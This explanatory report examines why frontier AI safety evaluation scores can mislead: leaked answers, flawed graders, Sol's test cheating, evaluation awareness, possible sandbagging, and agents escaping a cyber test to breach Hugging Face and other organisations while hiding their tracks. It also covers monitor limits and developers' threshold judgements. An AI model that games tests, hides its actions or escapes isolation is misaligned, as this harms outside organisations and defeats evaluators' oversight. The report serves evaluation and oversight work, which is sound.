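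## When a score misleads

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cyber test at the time. Once agents leave a test, their scores no longer measure what the evaluator intended, and much smaller faults can have the same effect. Faults can raise or lower a score, so readers can't correct for them by assuming every published score is slightly too high.

### Leaked answers

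A model can find a test's answers in something the evaluator never meant it to read, such as a file name or a comment in the code. Agent tasks are especially vulnerable because the model can explore the computer it works on.

OpenAI's retired protein-binding test was meant to hide from the model that only one of the five proteins in each task was right. But the name of an environment variable, a setting that programs on the computer can read, included "single_true". OpenAI found that some versions of the model saved during training had inferred from this name that exactly one protein was right.

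Knowing how many proteins are in the correct set makes guessing much easier. A model guessing blindly among the 31 possible sets would pick the right one about 3% of the time. If it knew the set contained one protein, it would guess right 20% of the time without knowing any biology, and the threshold was only 30%. GPT-6 Astra scored 0%, so the clue evidently didn't help the released model.

A score of 20% on a hard test wouldn't have looked suspicious. OpenAI found the leak by reading transcripts, the records of what the models wrote and did. Evaluators can also look for leaks before they use a test by giving a model the same computer with the real data removed. If the model still beats chance, it must be getting information from somewhere other than that data.

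### Graders that make mistakes

SEC-bench Pro came with a grader that often misjudged whether a demonstration depended on the intended flaw. The grader ran each demonstration on the vulnerable version of the browser engine, a version with the intended flaw repaired, and the latest version. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct solutions and never accepts a wrong one. A perfect model would score 90%. Models with true success rates of 80% and 95% would score 72% and 85.5%, so the gap between them would shrink from 15 percentage points to 13.5.

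One sign of this fault is that successive models level off at the same score, while people who read the rejected answers keep finding correct ones. OpenAI now uses an agent as a grader, which tests the cause more directly by checking whether fixing the intended part of the code would stop the demonstration from working.

The DNA-design test had a deeper problem because its grader was a predictive model. OpenAI checked the grader against a second family of predictors where one was available, but two predictors can share mistakes, particularly if they were trained on similar data.

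The fault could also have made Astra look worse than it was. Ledidi, the free program it was compared with, changes a sequence step by step to raise a predictor's score. If that predictor was similar to the grader, the grader's errors could have raised the scores of Ledidi's sequences. Astra's 11% win rate is therefore weak evidence that its sequences would have done worse in a laboratory, and only laboratory measurements could show whether they would.

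Graders of free text can favour long answers, which have more chances to mention something on the marking scheme. OpenAI corrects for this on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by deducting points for answers over 2,000 characters and adding points for shorter ones. The correction lowered the older GPT-5.5's score from 58.4 to 56.5 and raised Astra's from 56.9 to 58.3, putting Astra ahead. HealthBench doesn't test for dangerous abilities, but a model that grades written laboratory protocols could have the same bias. Evaluators can check for it by comparing scores with answer lengths, or by padding some answers with useless text and grading them again.

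### Cheating

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks in June but could not settle on a result because the model cheated so often. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

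METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treats a cheating run | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as a success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure, so the score measures how often the model did the task as set. This underestimates a model that could have done the task without cheating but found a shortcut first. It can also overestimate a model, because undetected cheating counts as success. Under this rule, Sol scores roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

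Counting cheating as success gives a model credit for any route to the right result. Finding a way into a hidden test suite takes skill, but not the skill that the programming tasks are meant to measure. An employer who needs working software gains nothing from a program that passes only because the model saw the tests.

Discarding the runs in which Sol cheated assumes that, without cheating, it would have succeeded on them as often as on the others. If Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, the result is too high, for the same reason that leaving out refused questions can skew a score. Discarding runs also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work.

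Suppose a model attempts 16-hour tasks eight times, with two honest successes, two honest failures and four runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs and 75% if cheating counts as success. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, the same eight runs give time horizons of 5.3, 16 and 48 hours respectively.

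METR considers none of its three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than one based on METR's own measurement. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

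The best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the task, because evaluators then don't have to decide how to count the old run. They can also state more clearly what the task forbids. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often models cheat, so two evaluators could get different cheating rates from the same model.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently, which could raise or lower its score. It might follow rules more carefully than usual, refuse a question it takes for a trap, or look for the grader instead of doing the task. It might also take risks because it thinks nothing in the test is real. OpenAI likens a test in which the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored to a test whose questions the model saw in training.

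Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by having another model read the tested model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions that it might be in a test. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original, real conversations. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception and sabotage, found much higher rates in its own scenarios. At a high reasoning setting, Astra voiced awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate rose to 50.6%.

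The difference between 9.6% and 50.6% probably has a lot to do with how artificial the scenarios were. OpenAI built its simulation from real employee tasks and tested its realism by having Sol pick the real conversation from a pair, one real and one simulated. Sol picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected for a perfect simulation.

Finding that a model is aware of being tested doesn't show how much that awareness changed its results. OpenAI compared Astra and Sol in the cases where neither model voiced awareness. Astra had about 57% fewer flags for severe misbehaviour than Sol in those cases, and 53% fewer across all cases. So voiced awareness doesn't explain why Astra did better.

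Similar reasoning applies to one of Apollo's results. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Astra had suspected a test in half of its runs and falsified nothing in those, its rate in the other half would have been 0.34%, far below Sol's 36%. But both calculations fail if Astra often recognises tests without writing it down. Apollo had only three days with the model and concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

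Researchers can look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how Anthropic did this in 2025. Anthropic found patterns of internal activity related to fake or suspicious content and suppressed them while the model ran. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. This is stronger evidence than counting the model's remarks about tests, because Anthropic changed the model's recognition of tests and observed the effect. Even with these patterns suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement.

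OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness than for GPT-6 Astra. That fits thezvi's suspicion that the newer model held back on OpenAI's biology tests. But the model improved a lot on Sequitur Research's biology tests, which it could presumably also recognise as tests, so awareness alone can't explain why the two sets of results differ.

The measured rates at which models recognise tests all come from alignment tests and simulated office work. Models probably recognise multiple-choice virology questions as tests very often, but these rates don't show how often, or whether it changes their answers. To find out, an evaluator could pose the same problem as an exam question and as an ordinary request from a scientist, then compare the answers.

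### Tests that models get out of

A model that is good enough at a hacking test may be able to break out of it, a risk that question sets don't carry. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, in which agents were supposed to attack only the test's targets. The agents broke out, got into Hugging Face's systems and tried to hide what they had done, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*.

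OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

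The incident is evidence about test design as well as about the model. OpenAI says that difficult ExploitGym problems were central to it. An agent with a nearly impossible task, a large budget and an instruction to keep trying will eventually run out of legitimate ideas. Evaluators need hard tasks to avoid saturation, but they can let the agent report that it is stuck and end the run without a penalty.

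Communication between agents also makes pass@k and the standard error unreliable, because both are calculated as if one attempt doesn't affect another. If one agent finds a solution and posts it where hundreds of others can read it, hundreds of successes might come from a single discovery.

Measuring what a model can do also makes the test less safe, because evaluators switch off the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that retrospective tests suggest the production safeguards of the time would have prevented the attack. But leaving them on would have lowered the capability score, so evaluators have to rely on isolating the test for protection.

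Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's public health insurance system, a packaging service for the programming language Ruby and a German coding forum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed similar failures on misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Since two developers made this kind of mistake, other evaluators should probably check that their own tests are isolated.

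After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. It also moved to a newer version of ExploitGym that is fully offline and doesn't let the model install software during a run. That makes cheating and escape harder, but real attackers can download tools and look things up, so an offline test may understate what a model could do for them. An agent in a later training run still got past internet filters and used a public chatbot. In response to the incidents, OpenAI added monitoring that should flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

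OpenAI also built a test to see whether a model would repeat the behaviour. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in the software around the test, where the model had no permission to go. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on this honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. Sol attacked that often even though it sometimes considered in its reasoning how the honeypot was constructed, so recognising an artificial situation doesn't always make a model behave better.

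The UK AI Security Institute tested for similar behaviour and got a very different result. It gave models difficult cyber challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident, and had other AI models simulate everything outside. Astra attacked simulated open-source projects that had nothing to do with its task. OpenAI reports that this happened in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when a sentence in the instructions more explicitly ruled it out.

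*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) gives the institute's later figures for a version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber filters. Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. In OpenAI's honeypot test, Sol did far worse than Astra. Both results could be right. Astra may have learned to leave the test's own infrastructure alone but not other people's software, or it may be better than Sol at completing these attacks. A single test can't show that one model generally respects boundaries better than the other.

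The institute's simulation was safe because Astra could not reach any real system, but it was also less convincing. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in them. If it attacked only when it correctly believed it was in a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies described real parts of their environment as simulated and then acted outside their instructions. A realistic test with a live connection would provide better evidence, but it could harm people who never agreed to take part.

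### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records the model's reasoning, its commands and what the computer returned, so it can often show why the model succeeded or failed, which a score can't do. OpenAI found the leaked protein clue in transcripts, and its new SEC-bench Pro grader checks the model's work before determining whether an answer counts. Evaluators should read transcripts of failures as well as successes, since a broken tool or a wrongly rejected answer shows up only among the failures.

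People can read only a sample of the transcripts. If a fault affects 2% of runs, 50 randomly chosen transcripts have a 64% chance of including at least one example, and it takes about 150 to raise the chance to 95%. A single transcript from a long cyber task may also run to millions of tokens. Evaluators therefore have other models do most of the reading, and people check what those models flag.

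Automated monitors also make mistakes, and when misbehaviour is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than real cases. OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work covered 54,218 tasks, and Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would have added about 540 false alarms. When OpenAI manually reviewed one test of whether models ask for consent, it found that most of the monitor's apparent misses came from disagreements with the grader, for example about which file operation needed permission.

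Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer. The UK institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol, though contamination may have inflated the estimate. It also found that Astra's written reasoning is more compressed than that of earlier models and more often contains phrases with no clear meaning. OpenAI reports that it probably could not reliably detect a model deliberately and covertly underperforming on a test.

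Outside evaluators often see less than the developer does. Apollo could not read Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness with that of GPT-5.5. The UK institute worked with summaries in some tests, and up to 80% of those summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. METR had access to Sol's full reasoning, which presumably helped it recognise cheating. A system card would be easier to judge if it stated how many transcripts the evaluators read, how they chose them and what faults they found.

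METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection. Evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether such a model had really improved, METR says, and testing before release doesn't provide that access.

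## From scores to a verdict

After testing, a developer has dozens of scores and must decide, for each area of risk, whether the model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI starts from indicative thresholds on individual tests. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic uses all the evidence to argue for an overall level of risk. At both companies, people still have to decide how much weight to give each result.

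### Pass marks at OpenAI

GPT-6 Astra scored above the mark on three of OpenAI's four tests for the High level in biology, or on two if refusals count as wrong answers. The marks alone don't determine how to classify a model with split results, and OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution.

OpenAI rated Astra below Critical in biology because it missed all four pass marks, but relied on expert judgement to rate it Critical in cyber. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system led to the cyber rating. In the browser attack, Astra escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems without giving a number, so OpenAI had to judge whether a few successful attacks were enough.

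### Overall judgement at Anthropic

The new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is based on flexibility and a "strong argument", according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report with its threat models, evidence, safeguards and a review of past decisions. Senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, can veto big advances. thezvi reads the policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time.

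System cards reflect the new approach. For Claude Sonnet 5, in June 2026, Anthropic tested the model's "overall level of risk" and noted that stronger Claude models already existed. Much of the argument for a stronger model can also apply to a weaker one. For Claude Mythos 5.2, in November, Anthropic reviewed each claim in its case on alignment and stated what had changed since the last model. Two of the eight main claims had become weaker, but Anthropic said it had more than enough other support for its conclusions. thezvi likes the format but worries that Anthropic could dismiss each small change and keep repeating an argument that no longer holds.

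The verdict depends heavily on the reasoning that connects it to the evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated the productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview at about fourfold but concluded that this was not a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. hugobowne lists Anthropic's reasons in *Section 2*. Anthropic could confidently trace the gains in its models to human research, and its measurements reflected earlier models. Early claims of large contributions by AI hadn't held up, and productivity doesn't translate one-for-one into progress.

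The last reason is the most contested. Anthropic observed a fourfold gain and estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fivefold speed-up of the researchers' work would probably be enough, and that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eightfold. Nobody has measured how much such gains speed up overall progress, so the observed gain could be anywhere from a tenth to most of what the threshold requires.

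### Stale marks and unauditable judgements

Anyone with the score and the threshold can see whether a model passed, and a developer that ignores the result has to explain why. But the thresholds stay fixed while the models improve. The leading model of mid-2025 already outscored 94% of expert virologists, so by September 2026 OpenAI learned little when another model passed the virology threshold.

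A judgement can also use evidence that has no score. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 partly because of the poor judgement it found in the experts' reports, which a percentage score could have hidden. But outsiders can't easily repeat that reasoning. thezvi calls these assessments "a function of vibes", in which the numbers go up and Anthropic decides whether they have gone up enough. He thinks most of the decisions are good but wants to know which numbers would have led to a different decision.

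Auditors with access to the data can catch some errors. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the section's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before fully automating it. In an updated review, which took into account corrections it expected Anthropic to make, METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence but still objected to the argument.

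### GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results

Evaluators disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra's biology capabilities. OpenAI's scores barely changed, Sequitur Research found large gains, and SecureBio's results were mixed. thezvi suspects that the model held back, and also sees signs of this in its answers to SecureBio and in some of the UK AI Security Institute's work. Holding back would not explain the large gains Sequitur found.

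A simpler explanation is that the tests measure different things. Small gains in reliability compound over a long workflow like Sequitur's, but not over the separate questions in OpenAI's tests for High. Raising a model's success rate from 90% to 95% per step would let it finish a ten-step task 60% of the time instead of 35%. On a test with 150 separate questions, the same improvement would raise the score by only five points, which could be due to chance. If this explanation is right, SecureBio's gains should be mostly on its longer tasks and its losses mostly on its knowledge questions.

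Sequitur's tests come closest to the fully automated route to Critical, so settling the matter by counting evaluators would be a mistake. OpenAI kept GPT-6.2 Astra at High but wrote that it was beginning to prepare for a Critical model in biology. That seems a reasonable response to a worrying result from a simulation. A good next step would be for one evaluator to run both models on both kinds of test, using versions that don't refuse. If the workflow scores still rose much more than the question scores, differences in how the evaluators ran the models couldn't explain the gap.

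### Whether Anthropic's research has doubled its pace

The dispute over AI research at Anthropic is odder because the two sides' estimates are almost the same. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Days later, in the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic estimated 1.88. It concluded that using the model internally had not doubled the overall pace of its AI research, the level at which its threshold applies.

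| | Anthropic, in the Mythos 5.2 card | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does internal use of the model double the pace of AI research? | How much faster are Anthropic's models improving on well-specified tasks? |
| Model | Mythos 5.2, a variant of the internal "Model 3" | All models up to the unreleased "Model 4" |
| Estimate (95% interval) | 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Conclusion | Below 2 | Probably about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

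Part of the difference comes from which models are counted, because newer models raise the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Model 3 finished training in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. METR directly tested an early version of Model 3, which was better at AI research than the Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic released. Anthropic's card for the smaller Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But by the time of the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic's estimate had caught up, so the choice of models explains little of the remaining disagreement.

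The definitions explain more of the difference. METR's 1.9 covers the whole speed-up, whatever caused it, whereas Anthropic's conclusion is about how much using a model contributes. Infobae reports that METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. That is 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. On this reading, Anthropic's conclusion is consistent with METR's numbers.

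The choice of baseline period could reverse the conclusion. Anthropic's yardstick has been twice the pace of 2018–2024, whereas METR judged that the pace had about doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025. If progress in that later period was already 25% faster than in 2018–2024, then 1.9 times the later pace is about 2.4 times the earlier one. But METR notes that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger than it is.

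Anthropic also had to decide how confident it needed to be that the true value was below 2. When it refitted its estimate 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher, as thezvi points out. "Below" is a defensible answer if it only has to be the more likely one, but the same results would count as crossing the threshold if Anthropic had to be confident. OpenAI's precautionary treatment of Astra in biology is closer to that stricter standard.

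Both estimates rest on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on vaguer work. thezvi adds that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's original index and has now caught up, which may explain some of the steeper trend. In informal polls on Slack, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

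Anthropic had been close to the threshold since the summer. In its public August report, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

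In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra judged that the threshold had already been crossed, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic later came to a similar conclusion. The day after it released Mythos 5.2, it updated its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Its policy applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" enough acceleration, and thezvi reports that the company had decided it met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The filing is consistent with the card, which drew a conclusion about one existing model, but someone who read only the card would have been wrong about where Anthropic stood under its own policy.

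### What outside evaluators get to see

METR worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed staff and saw data on training methods and computing power, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for future ones. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, but the companies it works with give it access and free use of their models.

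Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it and so make the risk worse. The argument is serious, but withholding the material also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much of it was dangerous to share.

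METR is unusually clear about the limits of its report. The agreement let it disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. The report opens with this disclosure and includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss. METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that the staff who did the work disagreed among themselves. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but says it isn't confident in this finding because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information.

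Evaluators usually get much less time. For example, Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio got a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra and a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, so it could tell whether a model was refusing a task or was unable to do it. METR and Epoch AI had so little time to test Claude Mythos Preview that hugobowne describes their results as a lower bound. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two.

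Some evaluators now assess companies as well as models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents used inside a company act against its wishes. METR states that, except where noted, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers of an outside report can't tell whether the developer removed the most important evidence.

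### What a report should contain

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out, under six headings, what a developer should report about a chemical or biological benchmark. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The table applies the main requirements to TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's test on errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, as reported for GPT-6 Astra.

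| STREAM asks for | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| The threat, and the result that would rule a capability in or out | Novices who lack laboratory skill; an indicative threshold of 36.4% |
| The number and type of questions, and how they were written and graded | Three written-answer questions on each of 52 procedures, composed by PhD scientists |
| The model version, its safeguards and the elicitation | A score for the ordinary version, which refused about 15% of the questions; no helpful-only score |
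| The score, its uncertainty and results under other conditions | 48.44%, or 63.46% with refusals counted as correct; no interval |
| Who the human experts were and how they did | 12 PhD scientists and their 80th percentile, but not their individual scores |
| The conclusion, what would overturn it, and any disagreements about it | Treated as High; further laboratory studies might change this |

The missing confidence interval matters here because the uncertainty in Astra's score depends on how the questions are related. If the 156 questions are independent, the score has a standard error of 4.0 points and is three standard errors above the threshold. But the questions come in groups of three, and if Astra always got all three right or all three wrong, the standard error would be 6.9 points and the score would be only 1.7 standard errors above the threshold. OpenAI could narrow down the standard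 error by publishing how often the three answers in a group are right or wrong together.

STREAM also asks developers to state what would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they wrote this down before seeing the results. "Further laboratory studies might change this" is a weak answer because it doesn't specify which results would. The requirement would be even more useful at Anthropic, which could keep its overall judgement and still state in advance, for example, what feasibility score in the experts' reports would put a model at CB-2. That would answer much of thezvi's criticism without bringing back a fixed mark for every test.

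If a detail would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. They also stress that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could meet every requirement with a test that has little to do with the threat.

The law requires less detail than STREAM. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summaries must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the act doesn't require developers to use any. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is voluntary, though signing it is one way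 to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to test their most capable models for systemic risks and to send a report on each to the EU's AI Office. They also agree to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

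## What a shared sample reveals about the full suite

Readers of a system card rarely see all the tasks behind its scores, so they have to judge the full test suite from a shared sample. How well they can do that depends on the sample's size and, often more, on how it was chosen.

### Examples, whole benchmarks and reported subsets

Some evaluators publish a few example items to show what a test is like. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which introduces the company's suite of attacks on current software and devices, describes several challenges and calls them "a subset of the current suite". In one, the model starts as an ordinary phone app with no special permissions and has to get a file out of the Downloads folder. In another, it has to write a data file that makes a program read memory it shouldn't. Irregular chose these examples to illustrate how it builds challenges, so there is no reason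 to expect their difficulty to be average.

Other evaluators publish a whole benchmark. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, released the code and test environments for all 41 of their browser-engine flaws, along with transcripts from the publicly available models they tested. Anyone can rerun the test or look up details that affect the score, such as the rule that a model may submit any number of attempts and keeps credit for every step it reaches. Even so, tests reported under the same benchmark name can use different tasks. Lee and Brumley count 898 tasks in ExploitGym, while OpenAI ran 869, presumably because they used different versions.

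An evaluator can report results on a subset of its tasks without publishing the tasks. The UK AI Security Institute does this in its headline chart, whose caption describes the tasks in each area as "representative subsets of our full suite". The institute does disclose that its private biology and chemistry sets each have more than 280 open-ended questions, and that experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

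A "representative" subset could be one that the institute drew at random, balanced by topic and difficulty, or filled with tasks its staff considered typical. All three methods are reasonable, but only a random draw lets a reader calculate how far the subset's score is likely to be from the full suite's.

### Why evaluators hold tasks back

The most obvious reason for withholding test details is that publishing them could be dangerous. The UK institute keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse, and Irregular gives only general descriptions of the flaws that GPT-6 Astra found, because some may still be present in systems that people use. In cyber security, even a task's title can be dangerous once a model has solved the task, because attackers can learn from it that a particular product has a flaw worth looking for.

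Evaluators also want to keep their tasks out of training data. For some of Irregular's challenges, grading depends on secrecy. To detect partial success on a phone, the company installs an app with a unique name. A model with access only to the browser shouldn't be able to find out which other apps are on the phone, so if the name appears in its reasoning, it has probably got past a protection. Graders couldn't conclude this if the model might have read the name in a published description of the task.

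Evaluators probably also withhold tasks for commercial reasons, although they mention these less. Unpublished tasks are a large part of what a private evaluator has to offer. OpenAI's debugging test consists of bugs from its own research, which could show competitors what the company is working on. Some of the data belongs to others, such as the companies and academics who supplied unpublished measurements for OpenAI's biology tests.

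Some of these reasons last longer than others. A software flaw becomes much less dangerous once the developer has fixed it and most users have installed the update, so an evaluator could then publish a task that uses it. Contamination stops mattering when the evaluator retires the test. A hazardous laboratory procedure may stay hazardous for decades. But in most cases, these reasons don't prevent an evaluator from publishing how many tasks a suite has, what areas they cover and how many each model solved.

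### What 20 random tasks would show

Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, or 38%. Suppose Irregular drew 20 of the 226 at random and published them with Astra's results.

Readers could see what access and tools the model starts with, what it has to achieve and how the test environment confirms success. They could also look for mistakes. If two of the 20 tasks accepted a solution that didn't work, the full suite would probably contain quite a few more like them.

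The 20 tasks would give only a rough idea of difficulty. Astra would have solved seven or eight of them in a typical draw. The standard error of the pass rate is 10.4 percentage points, with a small correction because no task can be drawn twice. In about 95% of draws, Astra's pass rate on the sample would be within about 20 points of its pass rate on the full suite, or between 18% and 58%. The sample could distinguish Astra from a model that solves almost everything, but not from one that solves half of the tasks. To get within 5 points as reliably, Irregular would have to publish about 140 of the 226 tasks.

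A random sample is also likely to miss rare kinds of task. FrontierCyber has only seven Elite challenges, the ones that Irregular expected to be hardest. The chance that a draw of 20 includes none of them is

(206/226) × (205/225) × … × (200/220) = 52%.

With 40 tasks, the chance would still be 25%. The missing tasks might be the ones that matter most, because OpenAI's Critical threshold is about hardened systems.

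Even readers who saw all seven Elite challenges could conclude little from Astra's failure to solve any of them. If the tasks are independent, seven failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 35% (0.65^7 is about 5%). If the sample included two Elite challenges, two failures would be compatible with a rate of up to 78%.

Tasks that come in families cause a similar problem. SRE-Bench's 262 tasks are variants of 19 programs. If each program has about the same number of variants, 20 random tasks would miss about six of the programs. A reader might think the sample gave a good overview of the test without having seen any tasks from nearly a third of the programs.

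The sample would also leave uncertain what proportion of the full suite each kind of task makes up. Irregular marks whether each FrontierCyber challenge requires finding a new flaw or only using a known one, because the two kinds measure different abilities. If five of the 20 shared tasks involved known flaws, the share in the full suite could easily be anywhere from a tenth to nearly half. The 86 successes would be much more alarming if nearly all of them required new discoveries.

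### When somebody chooses the sample

Evaluators seldom pick the tasks they share at random. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for how far the average of any sample is from the average of the whole, however somebody selected it. For a test suite, it becomes

sample pass rate − full pass rate = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of tasks shared, and σ is the standard deviation of the results in the full suite, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a pass rate of p. ρ is the correlation between a task being shared and being solved, which is 0 if solved and unsolved tasks are equally likely to be shared.

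The formula follows from algebra alone. Let R be 1 if a task is shared and 0 otherwise, and let G be 1 if it is solved and 0 otherwise. The sample's pass rate is the average of R × G over the full suite, divided by f. Subtracting the full suite's pass rate, which is the average of G, leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula.

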